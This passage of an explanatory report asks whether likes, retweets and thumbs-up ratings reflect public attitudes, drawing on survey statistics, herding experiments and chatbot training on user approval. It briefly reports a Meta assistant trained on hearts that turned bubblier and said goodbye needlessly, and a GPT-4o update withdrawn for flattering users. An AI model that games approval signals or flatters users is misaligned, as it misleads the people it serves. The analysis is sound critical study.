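# Likes, Retweets and Thumbs-Up: Whether Engagement Measures Public Attitudes, and What Follows for Training AI on User Approval

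## What likes and thumbs-up ratings measure, and what they are taken to show

Social media platforms count how many people like a post, share it, reply to it or stop to read it. AI chatbot companies keep similar counts, mostly of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on answers and of how often people come back. Journalists, politicians and researchers treat the social media counts as evidence of what the public thinks, while chatbot companies use theirs to decide how a model should behave. Both uses require inferring the views of a whole group from the recorded actions of a minority. How good that inference is depends a great deal on what the count is used for.

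On 12 August 2016 the US broadcaster NPR ran a story headlined "The Internet Can Turn Quickly – Even on Bernie Sanders", about Twitter's reaction to the senator buying a beachfront house. The story embedded three tweets. One of the two that were annoyed with Sanders came from @jenn_abrams, a fake American persona run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. In *The Twitter Exploit*, Lukito, Wells and colleagues (2018) searched 33 news outlets for the agency's 100 most retweeted accounts (those whose posts other users most often reposted). They found 116 articles in 32 of the outlets, and roughly two-thirds of the articles used the tweet as an example of opinion. They found no coverage of 20 of the agency's less retweeted accounts. Twenty accounts is a small sample, and 116 articles is a tiny part of what these outlets published, but the pattern is consistent with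 retweets getting the accounts noticed.

The chatbot case comes from Meta, whose assistant lets users press and hold an answer to attach a heart, which works like a thumbs-up. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the assistant to write answers that would get more hearts. In a live test, the most strongly trained version got 28% more. It also became bubblier in tone and started saying goodbye when there was no reason to, because users often leave a heart as they sign off.

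In this report, engagement means recorded user actions such as likes, shares, replies, clicks, time spent and return visits. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says that engineers choose which actions to record because they think those actions correlate with some value to the user or the platform. Engagement is therefore a proxy, something they measure in place of the value itself. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely users are to engage with them. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of action for each tweet, including retweeting, replying and lingering for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Such a system relies on revealed preferences, meaning what people's actions suggest they want. Stated preferences are what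 people say they want when asked. The two can differ, as they did for political tweets in the same researchers' audit of Twitter.

An approval signal is any sign that users like a model's answers that a company uses to train or select a model. It can come from users' behavior as well as their ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how researchers at Chai, a chatbot platform, counted an answer as engaging if the user then sent a set number of further messages, or if the user did not ask for a replacement answer.

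Public attitudes are the distribution of views in a defined population, including people who say nothing online. This definition is narrower than "public opinion", which McGregor, in *Social Media as Public Opinion*, treats as partly constructed by the methods used to measure it. She has a point, and a count of posts may be enough for someone who only wants to know how much people are complaining. But a journalist who writes that Americans are furious is making a claim about a share of Americans. Researchers usually measure that share with a probability survey, drawing people at random from a list that covers the population as nearly as possible and asking them all the same questions. Because the respondents are chosen at random, researchers can estimate the population's answers and calculate the margin of error. They can also use weighting to partly correct for people who refused or weren't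 on the list.

### Four steps from an attitude to a count

Survey methodologists have long catalogued the ways a survey can go wrong. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapted this catalogue to the traces people leave online, and kept its main division between hearing from the wrong people and measuring the wrong thing. Likes and ratings can differ from what a population thinks because of who is on the platform, who acts, what they were shown, and what the action means.

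Likes leave out people who do not use the service, and some accounts are bots. When the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo in August 2025, the analytics firm PeakMetrics flagged 44.5% of early mentions of the company as likely bot activity, Gizmodo reported. Hearing only from users is sometimes harmless for a chatbot company, for example when Meta wants to know only what its assistant's current users enjoy. It becomes a problem when the company draws conclusions about people in general or tries to learn why others left.

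Most users give no feedback. Meta's users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages, and the training data labelled all the others zero, whether the reader was bored, delighted or had already left. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) instead discarded conversations that Amazon Alexa users ended without giving a score from 1 to 5, and concedes in a footnote that this introduced "a significant bias". Neither method recovers what the silent users thought. The volume of complaints also reveals little about how many users share them. OpenAI reshaped its later models after users objected to losing GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model that they liked for its warmth, yet by the time the company announced the model's retirement, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Newer models had taken over some of that warmth by then, so the figure does not prove that few users had shared the complaint.

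People can also react only to what reaches them. On a ranked feed, earlier reactions help determine which posts people see, and each new reader can see the tally of those reactions beside a post. Platforms also remove some posts. *A thematic analysis of highly retweeted early COVID-19 tweets* (2020), which studied tweets with at least 100,000 retweets for what "resonates with the public", warns that such a collection leaves out misleading posts that many people believed. Chatbot users mostly see a single answer with no tally, so they rate it without seeing other people's reactions, but they cannot prefer an answer that the model never wrote.

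*Do Retweets indicate Interest, Trust, Agreement?* (Metaxas, Mustafaraj and colleagues, 2014) combined a user survey, a study of user profiles and a review of over 100 research publications. It concluded that a retweet usually does signal interest, trust and agreement, though much less so for journalists. That makes retweets better evidence than sceptics tend to assume. Other actions are harder to interpret. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people reply because they are angry and click because they are curious. An explicit like is stronger evidence than a click that someone values a post.

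Even a like can be hard to interpret. After a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, posts on X praising the killing drew 180,000 likes and 24,400 retweets, according to a count reported by NBC Connecticut. In a national survey soon afterwards, about eight in ten US adults held the killer responsible, but most also thought that insurers' profits and refusals to pay shared the blame (Thomson-Deveaux, 2024). A like on one of those posts might have meant approval of the murder, hatred of insurers or enjoyment of a joke.

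Any of these steps can fail while the others hold, as two examples show, and collecting more clicks would not fix either of these failures. The @jenn_abrams tweet was clear, but its author was not American. Meta randomly assigned real users to different versions of its assistant, so friendlier users could not explain why one version got more hearts, but users often gave a heart to mean "goodbye".

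### Levels, trends and comparisons

People use counts of likes to estimate a level (what share of the public approves), a trend (whether approval is rising) or a comparison (whether people like A better than B). A bathroom scale that reads five kilos heavy gives the wrong weight, but it still shows whether someone has gained weight and which of two people is heavier. Likes can similarly give the wrong level of approval but the right trend or comparison.

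Cracker Barrel is a neat example. President Trump told the company to bring back the old logo on the strength of the customer response, which he called "the ultimate poll", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash* (2025). YouGov then asked 1,002 US adults. Seventy-six per cent preferred the old design, so on the choice between two logos the uproar had pointed the right way, bots and all. But only 38% viewed the rebrand negatively, another 38% were neutral and 23% liked it. Anyone who had taken the level of public anger from the posts would have been well out. (Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had heard about the change by then, so the uproar may have moved some of the answers.)

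Likes are least suited to measuring how many people hold an attitude, because a count of likes has no proper denominator. Some 8.3 million accounts could have seen the posts about Thompson's killing. If every like came from a different account, about 2% of those accounts liked a post. The other 98% may have been appalled or indifferent, or may not have seen the posts. An Emerson poll, which did measure this, found that 22% of Democrats, 16% of independents and 12% of Republicans called the killer's actions acceptable, as did 41% of young voters, according to Axios' *41% of young voters say UnitedHealthcare CEO killing "acceptable"* (2024). Nobody could have worked out those figures from the likes. Similarly, *A Social Network Analysis of Tweets Related to Mandatory COVID-19 Vaccination* found that seven of the ten most retweeted Polish tweets on the subject opposed a mandate and three favoured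 it. This doesn't mean that 70% of Poles were opposed, because it only shows which tweets spread most.

Measuring a trend in opinion requires less accuracy than measuring its level, because a constant error doesn't affect the trend. Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2016), in *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter*, scored the emotional tone of tweets over seven years and found that it tracked surveyed consumer sentiment and ran three months ahead of President Obama's job approval. They used "appropriately filtered" tweets, and because they could choose the filter, some of the match could be due to chance. A change in who uses the platform, or in how it ranks posts, could also break the link even if nobody's opinion changed.

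A comparison between two options requires the error to be the same for both. Meta's test was weak on this point because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, which gives a version that says goodbye more often an advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% in the untreated model to 2.8% in the one that Meta trained hardest for hearts. Chatbot companies mostly need to compare versions, while news stories mostly imply an overall level of support, so an objection to one use may not apply to the other.

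### How approval reaches a model

A chatbot begins as a model trained to continue text. Its developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, and after that uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer scores them using a set of reward signals, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind the company's reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

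Since people cannot score millions of practice answers, companies train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. It can learn from single ratings, in which case it estimates the probability that a given answer will get a heart. Or it can learn from paired comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. The usual method for pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

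P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. A reward model built this way can therefore rank two answers without containing any information about whether people thought either was good.

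Meta trained its heart predictor on a million examples, raising the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. It trained two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, on paired judgements by hired annotators. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, and the highest-scoring one was used in the update. The version with a heart weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, but scored about 4% lower on helpfulness. The version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more hearts and scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

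Those gains came from an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users one of two or more versions of a product and compares what they do. The 28% gain was a rise from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if every prompt were independent, but they had randomised users, who each send many prompts, so the true margins are probably wider. This matters little for the larger gain, but the smaller one only just reached conventional statistical significance.

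Companies use approval again when they decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, the heart predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts once real users had the model. Han and colleagues therefore recommend blocking releases that score badly, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. It launched the April 2025 update of GPT-4o partly because of such results, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. If hearts reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting model can still pass a release test based on hearts.

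Meta's reason for choosing hearts is similarly circular. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of a new user's first-day messages that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Ten points is a hundred times the average rate, and coming back is itself engagement. The comparison shows that one proxy correlates with another, but it is still an assumption that either reflects satisfaction. Han and colleagues partly concede this when they say that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

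### The case for counting clicks

People who use these signals know most of this, and they have good reasons to keep using them. Cody and colleagues argue that surveys are slow and expensive, reach only people willing to take part, and cover only the topics that experts thought to ask about. Online traces cost little, come in very large samples, and record reactions within minutes of an event that no pollster foresaw. *Understanding public opinion to the introduction of minimum unit pricing in Scotland*, a study of tweets about a minimum price for alcohol, adds that software can sort the posts about as consistently as people can, and proposes the method as a supplement to polling.

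Traces also record what people do. Survey respondents know they are being studied and may give the respectable answer, whereas people online are usually unaware of being studied, as Sen and colleagues note. This advantage holds for clicks and viewing time, but it is weaker for a public retweet, which the user's followers will see, and stronger for a thumbs-up that only the company sees.

The argument for user ratings is harder to answer for chatbot training, where the practical alternative has usually been paid annotators following company guidelines rather than a random sample of the public. Han and colleagues object that a model trained this way learns the preferences researchers defined, which may not be those of the people who use it. User ratings at least come from those people, although a heart on one message in a thousand is weak evidence.

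## How selective participation and copying distort a count of approvals

How weak that evidence is depends less on how few users click than on whether the ones who click think differently from the rest. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much this matters. Take the average answer among the people who responded and subtract the average in the whole population. The result is always

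error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population who responded, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, a measure of how much people disagree. The important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between responding and holding the opinion. If approvers and everyone else are equally likely to respond, ρ and the error are both zero.

Meng's formula is an identity, so it holds however the data arose. To derive it, we give each person a 1 if they responded and a 0 if not. The error equals the covariance between these ones and zeros and people's opinions, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves the three terms above.

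Suppose an app has 1,000,000 users, and exactly half of them approve of a new feature. If 1.5% of the approvers click thumbs-up and 0.5% of the others click thumbs-down, the app records 7,500 thumbs-up and 2,500 thumbs-down. The clicks show 75% approval, which is 25 points too high. In Meng's terms, f is 0.01, σ is 0.5 and ρ is about 0.05. Asking four users chosen at random would be about as accurate as counting these 10,000 clicks, since the typical error for a random sample of four is 0.5/√4, or 25 points.

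A correlation of 0.05 is large relative to the values ρ can take. Meng shows that when 1% of people respond and opinion is evenly split, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1, the value it would take if only approvers clicked. Random sampling keeps it far smaller, typically around one divided by the square root of the population, or 0.001 for a million users.

More users would not help. If the app had 100 million users who clicked at the same rates, it would collect a million clicks, and 75% of them would still be approvals. But the conventional margin of error would shrink from under one point to under a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Trump. Even with a bias that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million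 people, would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Clicks alone are not enough to estimate ρ, because the data include only users who responded. If 75% of clicks are approvals, then perhaps 75% of users approve and everyone clicks at the same rate, or perhaps only 25% approve and they click nine times as readily as the rest. The identity also assumes that each recorded answer reflects the user's opinion. The Meta users who left a heart to say goodbye would add an error that the correlation between responding and opinion does not measure.

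### A test against the true figure

Researchers can calculate ρ only when they know the right answer from another source, which is rare for opinions. For Covid vaccination they had a close substitute, the count of doses kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys of American adults. Facebook and the Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University ran one, which drew about 250,000 responses a week from people who saw an invitation in their Facebook feed. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey reached people by text and email and got about 75,000 responses per round. The third, by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had only about 1,000. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a list of postal addresses, and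 gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. Axios-Ipsos overstated it by 4.2 points, and its margin of error contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

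Weighting did not fix the big surveys' errors. The Facebook survey's weights left out education and race, and its sample underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. That explains some of the error, but Household Pulse weighted for both and was still off by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos data using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. This made the estimate about one point worse, but it was still only 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of the difference must have come from who took part, in ways that age and gender do not capture. Weighting is still useful, and *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) found that it generally improved German estimates of vaccination. But a chatbot company that weighted its thumbs-up clicks by age and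 country should not expect the bias to disappear.

Small surveys are not always more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found that a telephone survey in India with a proper random design overstated vaccination by 14 points on average. The Indian version of the Facebook survey, which had roughly nine times as many respondents, was off by 37 points.

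Likes and ratings are probably less reliable than any of these surveys. Nobody invites a random sample of users to like a post, whereas Facebook at least chose at random which users to invite to its survey. The surveys also asked about a plain fact, whether someone had been vaccinated.

### When the bias cancels

When a chatbot company only needs to compare two responses, even a large bias may do no harm. The odds of approval are the number of approvers for each person who does not approve. If approvers are three times as likely to click as others, the odds among those who click are three times the true odds, whatever the true odds are. Suppose 60% of users like response A and 50% like response B. With the same threefold bias for both, measured approval would be 82% for A and 75% for B, which is far too high in both cases but still higher for A.

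The trouble starts when the response itself affects who clicks. Imagine a candid response and a flattering one, each of which satisfies 60% of the users who see it. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down at a rate of 2% in both cases. Satisfied users click thumbs-up at 1% for the candid response, but at 3% for the flattering one, perhaps because praise puts people in the mood to return the favour. These rates are invented too. For every 100,000 users who see each response, the clicks are:

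| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval among clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 600 | 800 | 43% |
| Flattering | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |

The flattering and candid responses satisfy the same number of people, but the flattering one appears to win by 26 points. It would still tie with the candid one if it satisfied only a third of its users.

A company that counted only thumbs-up would see the flattering response get three times as many as the other. As with Meta's goodbye hearts, random assignment would not remove this error, and collecting more clicks would only make the wrong result more statistically significant.

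The extra clicks may sometimes carry information. If people click more because they are more delighted, the flattering response has a real advantage, and a measure that treated all satisfied users alike would miss it. But the count combines how many people a response pleased, how much it pleased them and how strongly it prompted them to click. To separate these, the company would have to ask some of the users who did not click.

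Selective participation can distort trends even when people's response habits stay the same, because the size of the error depends on the true level of approval. Suppose approvers are always twice as likely to respond as others. When true approval is 10%, 18% of responses are approvals, and when it is 50%, 67% are. A 40-point rise in approval therefore looks like a 49-point rise.

Something like this may have happened in the vaccine surveys. Their errors grew from a few points in January 2021 to double figures in May, so the big surveys were wrong about how fast vaccination was rising as well as how many people had been vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues point out that the errors could grow even if each person's willingness to respond stayed the same. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft of the paper in *Big data, big problems*. They objected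 that the survey was meant to detect sudden local changes, for which a stable or slowly changing bias is tolerable. They also defended its ranking of states by vaccination rate. The ranking was poor in late March, when the states were so similar that even a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By early May its correlation with the official ranking had reached 0.8.

Yang and colleagues later quantified the disagreement by comparing the Facebook survey's accuracy with that of random samples. In a typical week, the survey was only as accurate as a random sample of 15 people for the level of vaccination in the US, but as accurate as one of about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. It also estimated the gap between women and men fairly well, at 5 points when the true gap was 7.

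Both sides were right because they were looking at different lengths of time. The typical error in the weekly change was only 0.7 points, but errors of that size in the same direction add up to about ten points over 14 weeks. The survey's error varied by roughly that much in these data, from 5 points to nearly 16. A company can therefore rely much more on week-to-week changes in its ratings than on a comparison of this year's ratings with last year's.

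A bias can change direction over time. Von Glasenapp compared 50 German surveys with official records for people aged 60 and over. All ten of the early surveys underestimated vaccination, while 29 of the 40 later ones overestimated it. A trend drawn from these surveys would therefore show a faster rise than the real one. But the surveys had different designs, so changing habits of response may not be the whole explanation.

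### When people copy one another

So far we have assumed that each person decides independently whether to click. But people on social media can see how many others have already clicked, and some copy them. Early popularity then brings further popularity, a process called cumulative advantage. The simplest model of it is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya.

An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each ball represents a like, and each draw represents a new user who copies an earlier like picked at random, without preferring either colour.

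The share of red balls settles as the urn fills. The first draw moves it from a half to either a third or two-thirds, but once there are a thousand balls, a single draw moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Where it settles depends on chance. If two-thirds of the balls are red, the next ball added will be red two times in three, so on average the share stays where it is and nothing pulls it back towards a half. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives a theorem which implies that every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so in half of all runs one colour ends up with at least three-quarters of the balls.

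In the urn, a steady 80% share reflects only which colour happened to be drawn more often early on. Running the whole process again could easily produce 80% for the other colour. Yet anyone who saw a tally stay at 80% through thousands of new votes would naturally take it for a real preference.

The result depends on how strongly people copy. In the basic urn, a colour with twice as many balls is twice as likely to be drawn. If it were four times as likely, one colour would eventually win every draw, whereas if it were less than twice as likely, the two colours would end up with equal shares. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) covers both cases. Starting with more balls also tends to keep the final share closer to a half. If the urn begins with ten balls of each colour, as if twenty people had voted before anyone could see the tally, the final share lands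 within about 11 percentage points of a half roughly two times in three.

Not all real users copy. Suppose that nine in ten follow the tally and one in ten ignores it, again an invented figure. The share then drifts towards what the independent users prefer, but the expected gap halves only each time the total number of likes grows about a thousandfold. A post that went from ten likes to ten thousand would still have, on average, about half the gap that chance created in its first ten likes. Most posts stop attracting attention long before the independent users could correct the count.

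Chatbot users normally don't see a count of other users' ratings, so earlier ratings could influence later ones only through the model, if a company retrained it on them.

### When popularity decides what people see

Copying doesn't help in the urn example because there is nothing to learn from other people's choices, but popularity carries information when some options really are better. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) studied when following popularity helps. They simulated a market of 1,000 items, each with a quality score between 0 and 1. They defined quality as the chance that people pick an item when they cannot see its popularity. Experimenters can estimate this by hiding the counts, as in the Music Lab song experiments.

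At each step, a simulated user chooses an item either by quality or from a popularity ranking. When users choose by quality, an item scoring 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.4. When they use the ranking, items near the top are the most likely to be chosen. The researchers varied how often users relied on the ranking and how quickly their attention fell as they went down it.

The items users chose had an average quality of 0.67 when users ignored popularity and 0.5, no better than picking at random, when they relied on it entirely. Between those extremes, the result depended on how quickly attention fell off down the ranking. When the second item got about half as much attention as the first and the third about a third as much, users did best by following the ranking roughly 30% of the time. Moderate copying helped because people choosing by quality still pick many mediocre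 items, and the ranking pooled what they had found. When users looked much further down the list, the ranking added nothing useful, and when they barely looked past the top, the items that led early tended to stay ahead. In both cases, users did best by ignoring popularity.

This is a good argument for showing people what is popular, within limits, but a weaker one for treating popularity as a measure of preference. Ciampaglia and colleagues also measured how closely the popularity ranking matched the quality ranking. Any reliance on the popularity ranking made the match worse, though only slightly when the reliance was modest. A bestseller list can help readers find good books and still reflect their tastes less accurately than it would if they had chosen books without seeing such a list.

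The simulation also gives every user the same influence, which is not how likes work. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a platform that ranks news by its combined clicks and likes and chooses how much weight likes get. In the model, people like only items close to their own views, and those with extreme views like items more often. Giving likes more weight raises engagement, but it also moves extreme items up the ranking, where moderates click on them too. What people read becomes more polarised and, on average, further from the truth. Selective participation and copying reinforce each other in this model, because the people most inclined to click determine what everyone else sees.

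The conclusion depends heavily on extreme users being more active. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, found that pattern in an experiment where people clicked on news items and could then highlight them. They then ran a live version, in which each person's choices changed the ranking that later participants saw. One ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The second gave highlights a large bonus and mostly kept the choices of left, centre and right participants separate. It led people to click on more extreme and more polarised news. Because the two rankings differed in both respects, the effect of each change cannot be separated. The researchers also measured what people clicked on, not whether they changed their minds.

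### Choices people do not endorse

Ciampaglia and colleagues treat what people choose when left alone as the standard of quality. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, doubt that even these choices show what people want. Their example is a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill. If people are like this, a platform could record everything its users did, with none of them copying each other, and still get their preferences wrong.

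Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. After each post or video, there is a probability p that the item has hooked system 1, in which case the user carries on automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2's interest also has a natural end: after each item, it remains interested with probability q. If an item is worth v on average while that interest lasts, and the same time would be worth W elsewhere, then for a user who visits at all

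expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit the user wanted. The second covers the overrun, when the user has had enough but keeps scrolling. Overrun adds to the time spent but subtracts from the benefit.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.2 and q is 0.9, and the content never hooks system 1. The user views 10 items on average and gains 2 units of benefit. If the platform makes its content more "moreish", the paper's word for the pull of one more item, and raises p to two-thirds, the user views 12 items and gains nothing. If the platform instead holds the user's real interest for longer, raising q until the wanted part of the visit lasts 12 items, the user also views 12 items but gains 2.4 units. The two changes would look identical in an A/B test of time spent.

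If the platform pushed p any higher in this example, the user would lose more from a visit than they gained and would stay away. As p increased, engagement would rise steadily until this point and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit. They suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. The prediction assumes that users correctly judge in advance how a visit will turn out. People who underestimate how much they will scroll would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off.

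In the model, engagement sometimes rises with benefit to users. If items have no moreishness and each item's value is fixed, longer visits mean happier users. If more moreish items are also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point, then diverge. So the same metric could work for one kind of content and fail for another, and a platform would need other evidence to find out which kind it has.

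For chatbots, the model casts doubt most directly on measures like Chai's, which treated further messages as a sign that an answer was engaging. Return visits are a somewhat better measure because, in the model, system 2 decides whether to visit. They show that users expect to gain something, but not how much.

The model also involves a value judgement, because it gives system 1's enjoyment no weight. A person who regrets an evening of silly videos may still have enjoyed it. Kleinberg and colleagues openly side with the long-term self, which seems right for habits that people are trying to break. It is less obviously right for a thumbs-up, which the model does not cover. Clicking one takes a little deliberate effort, so it may reflect more thought than scrolling does, but a user who has just received a compliment could also click on impulse.

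## Experiments in which people can see what others chose

Each post on a real platform has only one history, so nobody can check whether it would have done as well after a different start. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided this problem by running the same music chart several times with different people.

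Their website, Music Lab, drew 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans from a site popular with teenagers. It offered them 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew. The researchers had dropped any band that toured widely or had a large online following, and they showed the list to a student-radio DJ and a music editor, neither of whom recognised any of the names. When they asked participants about a few other bands, about 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had invented, so answers to direct questions can be unreliable too.

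Participants picked a song from the menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it free. The site randomly assigned a fifth of participants to an independent condition, where the menu listed only bands and titles. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. If the worlds' download charts differed by more than ordinary sampling variation, the cause had to be people reacting to the counts.

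The first 7,149 participants saw the songs in a grid, in random order. The other 7,192 saw a single column, and in their eight worlds the site put the most downloaded song at the top. Ranking strongly affected which songs people played. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants who saw download counts in the grid had about a 20% chance of playing the song that was then most popular, and about a 7% chance of playing an average one. With the ranked list, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

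### How the charts differed

The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. They measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use to measure income inequality. It is the average gap in share between two randomly chosen songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has all the downloads.

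The ranked charts made tastes look much more lopsided than they were. In the grid version, the Gini coefficient for downloads was 0.24 when people chose independently and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds where they saw download counts. In the ranked version, it was 0.19 for independent choices and between 0.45 and 0.56 with counts. The average song had about 2% of the downloads, so a Gini of 0.19 means that two random songs typically differed by 0.8 percentage points of share, and 0.50, roughly the average for the ranked worlds, means a difference of 2.1 points.

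To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues averaged the difference in each song's share between every pair of worlds, then averaged the results across songs. Two groups of 700 people would differ a little by chance even if nobody copied anyone. The researchers estimated this chance difference by repeatedly comparing random halves of the 1,400 independent participants. In both versions, the worlds with counts differed from one another significantly more than they would by chance. They differed by about 50% more in the ranked version than in the grid, although this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

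Still, the songs that appealed most to the independent participants rarely did badly, and those that appealed least rarely did very well. Almost any other result was possible. The most appealing songs varied most in their share of downloads, and might be modest successes in one world and runaway hits in another.

Averaging songs' ranks across worlds removed much of the effect of luck. The songs' average ranks in the eight grid worlds correlated at 0.93 with their average ranks in the eight ranked worlds.

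### A false chart and a different crowd

*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, tested whether songs falsely shown as popular would become popular. It inverted a real chart, so that unpopular songs started with the download counts that popular ones had earned. One song with 10 downloads, for instance, started with 31, according to the files in Salganik (2008), *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*. Some participants entered one of two worlds with the inverted chart, others entered a world with the true chart, and a large independent group saw no counts.

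For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the chart as a whole did not stay upside down. It still matched the songs' appeal less well than it would have without the interference. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded less, about 1.1 songs each compared with 1.4 in the world with the true chart, presumably because they were following the chart to songs they didn't much like.

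A good song can recover only if some people try it despite its low position. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues that their choices give others a reason to try it too, which can eventually put the better option in the lead. Music Lab may have made this unusually easy because it listed only 48 songs, and in the earlier ranked experiment participants were slightly more likely to play the songs at the very bottom of the list than those a little higher up. A post ranked ten-thousandth in a feed has no similar chance of being tried.

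Salganik and Watts also repeated the ranked experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, recruited mainly by emailing people from an unrelated study. These participants played twice as many songs as the teenagers and gave them lower ratings, averaging 2.6 stars rather than 3.3. Visible counts again made success more unequal and less predictable. The replication provides less evidence than the original because it had only two worlds with counts, and so only one pair to compare. It also isn't fully separate from the 2008 study. The participant numbers in the three papers add up to 2,211 more than the 27,267 people who took part across all the experiments, so the papers must share that many people.

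Changing the crowd changed which songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two older ones. Salganik and Watts then tested how well someone could have forecast the ranked charts, compared with guessing that all 48 songs would get equal shares. Knowing what the independent teenagers had downloaded reduced the error for the teenage worlds by 16%, and the same information about the older group reduced the error for its worlds by 38%. Knowing a chart from the other crowd's worlds reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other. The other crowd's independent choices were a better guide than its charts.

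This is directly relevant to using retweets as evidence about a wider public. When people follow one another's choices, the resulting chart gives less information about a different population than the same people's independent choices would. The researchers call the forecasting results "purely suggestive", rightly, since they are based on only 48 songs and two crowds.

### What people try and what they keep

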